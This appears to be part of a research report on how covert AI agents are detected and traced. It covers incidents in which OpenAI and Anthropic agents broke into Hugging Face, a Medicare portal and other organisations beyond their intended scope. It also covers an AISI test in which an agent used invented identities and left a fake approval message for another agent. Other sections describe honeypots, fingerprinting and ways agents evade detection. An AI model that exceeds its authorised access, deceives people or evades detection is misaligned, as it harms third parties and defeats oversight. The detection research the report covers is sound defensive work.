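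OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the analysis is 91 pages long and focuses on how the agents worked together through the message board. OpenAI limited the two groups to events from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover the warnings of May and June.

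### The Medicare portal

OpenAI then reviewed its older records and found another case. An internal agent had been researching public spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it got past the restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that the government later gave to parliament, reports that the agent read both public and non-public files. According to OpenAI, the agent also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

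Services Australia, which runs the site, doesn't seem to have noticed the breach. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The agent entered through a public interface and did no obvious damage.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date of discovery. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the site on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned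 of it on 24 September.

Press reports generally say OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. On Australian time, it took 83 days. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the breach and about 29 more to tell the agency. The government announced it publicly 14 days later, 97 days after the breach. OpenAI said it spent the roughly 29 days after noticing the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

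A developer that publishes its failures may not publish all of them promptly. On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. The Australian breach, which involved a government, wasn't among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because the framework sets a slower process for incidents that affect third parties.

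Accounts also differ on how many Australian systems were involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four, while TechRadar describes the other three as possibly affected. Information Age says the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### Anthropic's disclosure and a British test

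On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. These agents had also strayed, since Anthropic had not meant them to reach real targets. The public learned of the breaches from Anthropic, up to 120 days after the first. It is unclear whether any of the three organisations had already noticed an intruder.

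The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen agents take on false identities in its own tests. Willison describes a diagram of an episode in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and left a fake message for the next AI agent, claiming that its pull request had been approved. A suspicious user tested the code, and someone warned in the discussion that it contained malware. The agent's account denied this.

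The agent was exposed by its code rather than its false names. The warning was only about malware, which a human attacker could have submitted under the same names. AISI knew an agent was responsible because it was running the agent. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI's supply-chain tests, in which an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, took place in simulation. The people who raised the alarm may therefore also have been simulated, so the episode is weak evidence of how quickly a real project would react.

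### The delays compared

The table counts days from the start of each act. It gives a range or an upper limit for the Reddit accounts and the Anthropic breaches because only the month in which each began is known.

| Case | Date of the act | Who noticed, when, and from what | Days until noticed | Days until the public knew who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | November 2024 to March 2025 | Moderators, by 26 April 2025, from the researchers' notice | At most 176 | 147 to 176 |
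| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 13–15 July, from a combination of security alerts | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (Australian time) | OpenAI, by 12 August, from a review of old runs | At most 54 | 97 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July; the first trace is unclear | Unclear | At most 120 |
| AISI's test runs | Unclear | A user, from testing the code | Unclear | Does not apply, since AISI ran the test |

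The Hugging Face case was the only one of the five in which traces found by an outsider helped to identify the operator. Hugging Face had the stolen credentials, the storage account and the server name, but could not identify the operator from them until OpenAI recognised them. In the other cases, the operator or developer supplied the link between the agent and its operator. In the MJ Rathbun case, readers could show from GitHub that software was at work, but they never publicly named the operator.

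But the outside evidence mattered more than this count suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, OpenAI might have had no reason to search billions of old runs, and the Australian government might still not know about the breach.

How quickly an agent was detected seems to have depended mainly on how much harm it did. At Hugging Face, agents took over servers and collected passwords, and the company noticed within days. In Australia, the agent mostly read files, and apparently nobody noticed until its developer looked. The Reddit comments involved no break-in and set off only the spam filters. This is just a guess from a few cases, but it fits with the fact that defenders were looking for intruders and spam, not agents in particular.

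The company that provides the model can also discover an undeclared agent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations at once. The group meant to stay hidden, but it was sending its instructions through Anthropic's service. Other operators give themselves away by accident. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks could identify the model (DeepSeek) and the agent software (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed. As at Hugging Face, the most informative evidence available to outsiders was an internal record made accessible by mistake.

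The table leaves out agents that nobody noticed and those whose developers noticed and said nothing, so the typical delay for a covert agent could be much longer.

### Looking for agents with a decoy server

Palisade Research has tried to find hacking agents without waiting for anyone to disclose them. Its honeypot, a decoy server that looks easy to break into, tests whoever connects. Palisade's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* describes two tests. The first is a planted instruction or a question that requires some understanding, such as "What sound do cats make?" An ordinary attack script can't respond correctly, but a person could, perhaps while pretending to be an AI, so the second test is the speed of the reply.

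| Visitor | Answers the question | Answers faster than a person could |
|---|---|---|
| Attack script | No | Does not apply |
| Person playing along | Yes | No |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes |

Palisade calls a visitor a potential agent if it passes the first test and a confirmed agent if it passes both. A script that forwards every question to a language model would also pass both tests, so "confirmed" means that a model was answering, but the visitor could still be a fixed program that calls the model.

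*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Reworr and Volkov, reported the project's first results, 8,130,731 attacks and 8 potential agents in about three months. The most recent counts are from a December 2025 copy of the project's dashboard, in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. By then the decoy had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones.

The second 8.5 million interactions produced 6 more potential agents, compared with 8 from the first 8.1 million. The rate stayed at around one in a million through a year in which agents became far more capable. Attackers may have had little use for agents against a server that a simple script could get into. Newer agents may also have stopped obeying planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and an agent that ignores them counts as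 an ordinary bot.

The dashboard's list of origins shows that the 14 potential agents were 14 attempts from only seven internet addresses. Two of those addresses are almost identical and probably belong to the same network, so there could have been seven operators or fewer. All three confirmed agents came from addresses that appeared once.

Even if only one agent in a hundred took the bait, agents would have made about 1,400 attempts in total, still less than 0.01% of all interactions. Their share of attackers would be higher, perhaps by a lot, because one address alone made 156,368 attempts, while no suspected agent made more than four. The counts also stop before the incidents of 2026. A decoy that waits for random attackers would have missed those anyway, because the agents were looking for answers to particular tasks.

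Pasquini and colleagues have designed decoys that don't depend on an agent obeying a planted instruction. Their idea is to put something that the agent wants behind a request that different agents answer differently. A decoy might hold passwords, for instance, and release them only to a visitor who first writes a short record explaining a change to the system. They define the discriminating power δ of a request g as:

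δ(g) = average of TV(g(A), g(B)) over pairs of different agents A and B

Here g(A) is the probability distribution of agent A's answers, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two such distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. A login form has a δ of about 0 if every agent enters the same common username. A free-text explanation has a much higher δ because models use different wording and include different details.

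The decoy may also prompt the agent to name its model, as if this were a routine part of connecting. The software accepts a plausible answer and otherwise compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. In tests with 15 models, this method identified the right one in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Separate checks of how the software around the model behaves identified which of four agent programs was running 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, many of the stated names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

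These were the researchers' own agents, so the results don't show how many agents are operating undeclared. The method also identifies only the model, not the person using it, and popular models have many users. The writing test always picks the closest match from its collection of known models, so it would misidentify any model outside that collection. The main attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, so outsiders would have had no samples of its writing to compare.

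## Which traces a covert deployment would still leave

Every known agent either announced itself or was discovered, so any claim about hidden ones is an inference. A trace from a known case should appear in a hidden one only if its cause remains when the operator wants secrecy. Rob Pike saw the name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" on his thank-you email because Sage chose to display it, and a covert operator would not. MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours without a break because software doesn't need rest, which is also true of a covert agent. The operator can still schedule breaks, so continuous activity is only a likely trace, and how likely depends on what the operator would lose by pausing the agent.

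### Traces that the operator chose to leave

Much of the best evidence about agents exists because someone chose to disclose it. AI Village's agents use their models' names, and Sage publishes their logs. Moltbook linked agents to their owners through verification posts on X. A covert operator would disclose none of this, and the lack of such disclosures wouldn't distinguish a covert agent's account from an ordinary person's, which lacks them too.

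Projects also choose whether to publish their wallets. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), the IC3 study of agent treasuries, graded ten crypto projects by how well an outsider could trace their trades. The projects that had sold tokens to the public were easier to trace, partly because token holders wanted to inspect them. Four others operated through their customers' own wallets, and the researchers couldn't find enough traceable activity to verify anything. Those four were advertising their agents, so a project that wanted to hide is unlikely to be easier to trace. Even when someone has tied a wallet to an agent, the ledger doesn't show who ordered a trade.

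### Traces that come from running an agent

Other traces come from the agent's work itself. Some depend more than others on a careless operator, and all of them resemble traces that innocent activity can leave.

| Trace | Supporting case | Dependence on carelessness | Ordinary activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity without sleep | MJ Rathbun's 59 hours | High, since the operator controls the running hours | Scripts, scheduled posts, accounts that several people share |
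| Speed and breadth of work | About 17,600 actions in four and a half days at Hugging Face | Moderate, since slower or narrower work achieves less | Scripts, teams, a programmer with an AI coding tool |
| Habits of text | Decoy servers that recognised models by their writing | Low if the agent writes everything, higher if a person could have rewritten it | People who paste text from chatbots |
| Leakage about the owner | Moltbook agents that disclosed personal details | High, since it depends on what the owner lets the agent read | People who write about themselves |
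| Payments for computing | No case found through payments | Low, since someone has to pay | Every other customer of the same companies |
| Browser and connection details | Test websites that told agents from people | Moderate, since default settings are the easiest to recognise | Unusual browsers, ordinary browser automation |

The evidence on sleep is strong for MJ Rathbun, but it comes from one account on GitHub, where activity times are public. Although activity without a break for sleep can suggest an agent, the timing tests on Moltbook showed that a quiet night or an irregular schedule doesn't point to a person.

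Speed and breadth together are more informative than either alone. A script can do one task quickly and a person can do many slowly, but neither explains an account that writes code, researches a stranger and publishes essays within hours. A programmer using an AI coding tool could now do this, so the pattern doesn't prove that an agent is working autonomously. Hugging Face also had the agent's own logs, which few targets will have.

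Identifying agents by their writing style easily leads to false accusations. Under Shambaugh's post about MJ Rathbun's operator, a reader complained that AI agents were using the comments to promote their code. One commenter protested that there was no proof, admitting that AI had written the comment but saying that a person was behind it. Both could be right that AI wrote the text, but nothing in the thread could settle who had posted it. Researchers have had more success with decoys, which can require a visitor to write a long explanation. On social media, an observer has only what the account posts, which may be short or edited by hand.

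Leaked details about the owner could reveal more than the other traces because they point to a person. The Moltbook agents that Luo and colleagues studied could often draw on their owners' files and conversations, but MJ Rathbun's operator kept personal files out of the agent's reach. An outsider who doesn't know the owner also can't tell which details an agent has invented.

Payments are the hardest trace to avoid entirely, because every action an agent takes uses computing that someone has to buy. They are also the least tested. Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 shows that a model company can notice a covert operator among its customers, but no published test appears to have used payment records to find one. A supplier may see only part of the work, as each of MJ Rathbun's model companies did. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own hardware, the purchase looks like any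 other purchase of computers.

### What websites and decoys can measure

In 2026, several research groups tested whether a website could recognise an agent that didn't identify itself. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to nine sites with different bot defences. OpenClaw got past every defence, and so did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with one of the two models they tried.

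The researchers then trained a classifier on three kinds of data from 1,370 visits by agents, people and ordinary browser automation:

- **Internet address:** this alone identified the type of visitor 59.6% of the time.
- **The opening message of the encrypted connection:** its format depends on the visitor's software, and it gave 45.4%.
- **Browser details:** screen size, permissions, the number of processor cores and similar properties gave 93.1%.

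All three together gave 99.3%. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to spot. An agent on its operator's laptop shared the operator's internet address and often the same browser, so only the browser details distinguished it from a person.

The 99.3% result is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake real people for agents. The human visits came from the researchers' two Linux machines, and the training data included visits from both. Visitors to a real website use thousands of combinations of device, browser and add-on, some of which may look as unusual as an agent's.

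*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded what six agents and 30 human participants did on web pages. One task had a button that appeared only when the cursor passed over a panel, and another had answer buttons whose hidden labels didn't match their visible text. Mouse movements, keystrokes and similar behaviour separated the agents and the human participants without error. One agent, Skyvern, filled in text boxes without pressing a key.

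Timing did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.542 for recognising people. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The perfect result from behaviour may be partly specific to the test site, because four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 trials. That would make them easy to recognise there but not on a site without such a task.

Other work identifies the model behind an agent after it has visited a website. According to Pasquini and colleagues, *Known By Their Actions* (2026) distinguished 14 models behind browsing agents by the actions and timings that a website records. Pasquini and colleagues' own decoys can also identify the software around the model. A decoy might leave a request unanswered and measure how long the visitor waits, because each agent program has its own time limit for slow commands. It might also supply a password and check whether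 the visitor later sends back all of it, since some programs mask part of a password before the model reads it.

These experiments also showed that a false name is poor evidence of an intention to hide. When the decoys prompted agents to name the model they were running, the agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. Most of these were placeholders or the names of retired models.

All of these tests require the agent to visit a website or server whose owner records details the public never sees, so someone who only reads an account's posts can't use them. Browser tests would also have missed MJ Rathbun, which didn't need a browser because it acted through GitHub's command-line tool.

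The most direct sign of an agent is its connection to a language model, which usually runs between the operator's machine and the model company. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a program that looks for this connection on an organisation's own computers. The program raised no false alarms in nine harmless episodes, including three in which software behaved exactly like an agent. It could rule out those three only because it examined more than behaviour, and outsiders can often observe only behaviour.

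### What care would cost

The strongest objection to using known agents to predict what traces a covert one would leave is that most of the known traces came from operators' carelessness or indifference. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't try to pass it off as a person, and OpenAI didn't know its agents had reached Hugging Face. A careful operator might leave none of the traces that exposed these agents. The Zurich accounts on Reddit support the objection, because people reviewed every comment and apparently nobody linked the accounts to the experiment before the team disclosed it.

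The usual reply is that a covert deployment has to be slower or smaller, or use more human labour. The Hugging Face intruder worked around the clock. Had it worked at the same pace for only eight hours a day, its 17,600 actions would have taken about 13 and a half days, and Hugging Face noticed the real attack within four. Human review also takes a lot of labour at scale. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook posted 118,199 comments in one day. Checking those at one minute each would have taken about 246 people working eight hours.

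But the Zurich team posted only about 14 comments a day, which would take about a quarter of an hour to check at that rate. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that a large, fast and varied operation could stay hidden for long, but little reason to doubt that small ones exist. A small operation may be enough to sway a forum or befriend a programmer.

Tests of concealment give mixed results. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of two agents often made them easier to detect, because the disguise produced combinations of settings that real browsers rarely have. Pasquini and colleagues, however, cite an attacking agent that recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included a few lines listing clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

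Nobody seems to have measured how much less work an agent gets done as its operator takes more care. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person convincingly in every respect would be expensive, but they leave the experiment to future work and concede that their method would miss a perfect imitation. The reply also depends on a person having to do the checking. If software can do it well enough, most of that labour is unnecessary.

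### False alarms on a large platform

Even a test that works on hidden agents can be nearly useless if they are rare. Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and that hidden agents run 100 of them. A test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts:

- True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The test flags 10,089 accounts, of which 90, or about one in 112, are hidden agents. A moderator who banned every flagged account would ban 9,999 innocent ones.

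Requiring a second test to agree helps a great deal if the two are independent. If the second test has the same error rates and both must fire:

- True alarms: 0.90 × 0.90 × 100 = 81
- False alarms: 0.01 × 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 100

Now about 45% of the flagged accounts are hidden agents, which is enough to justify a closer look at each.

Two tests are independent here if an innocent account that fails one is no more likely than other innocent accounts to fail the other. That is doubtful for most of the traces above. For example, an account that publishes weather warnings from a script would fail both a test for activity without sleep and a test for very regular posting, because it is automated.

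If 5,000 of the innocent accounts are automated in this way and always fail both tests, they account for about half of each test's false alarms. The second test removes nearly all the chance errors but none of these accounts, leaving about 5,025 false alarms alongside the 81 agents. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are hidden agents, so the second test helps very little.

*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that an earlier version of its detector mistook ordinary automation for an agent. The detector treated a common developer setting as a sign of a connection to a language model, so any program that ran commands with that setting in place could look like an agent.

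Two tests work best together when they misclassify different visitors, as with the planted instruction and speed test in Palisade's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Speed alone could not have separated agents from ordinary attack scripts, because most scripts replied within 1.7 seconds, about as fast as the agents in the researchers' trials. But speed cast doubt on one visitor that obeyed the planted instruction, because it often took more than ten seconds over a command, which suggested a human was typing.

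The published accuracy figures don't come close to showing that a test is good enough for a large platform. For half its alarms to be right, a single test that catches 90 agents on the example platform could flag no more than about one in 11,000 innocent accounts. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no errors on 30 people, but a test that wrongly flagged 9.5% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching that result, and it would raise about 95,000 false alarms on the example platform. The 90% detection rate is no more reliable, because researchers measure detection on agents they run themselves, and a careful operator's agents may be much harder to catch.

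### Presence, direction and operator

All of this concerns whether an agent is present. The questions of whether the agent acted without direction and who was running it each need their own evidence, though people often treat them as settled once an agent is found.

Lewis describes an agent called Tom that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it. According to Tom's blog, Tom was a bot and had chosen the articles itself, and the editors had wanted to know, "Is there a human behind this, and if so, who are they?" The admission that Tom was a bot is fair evidence that an agent was present. The claim about choosing the articles is much weaker, because Tom's operator could have supplied a list or written the blog post. Neither statement identifies the operator.

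Showing that an agent acted without direction requires the operator's records, as in MJ Rathbun's case, and is slow even with full cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to understand what the agents at Hugging Face had been doing. They already knew who ran the agents, and they had far more evidence than an outsider who can see only an account's posts.

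Identifying the operator requires a link to a person or organisation, such as a billing record, a server name that someone recognises or a personal detail that the agent accidentally reveals. The name of the model isn't enough, as the misplaced blame for Rob Pike's email showed. Recognising the agent software as well would rule out few other operators if the software were as popular as OpenClaw.

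An unreleased model would be an exception, since its developer may be the only one able to run it. A match would be strong evidence against that developer, if outsiders had samples of the model's writing to compare.
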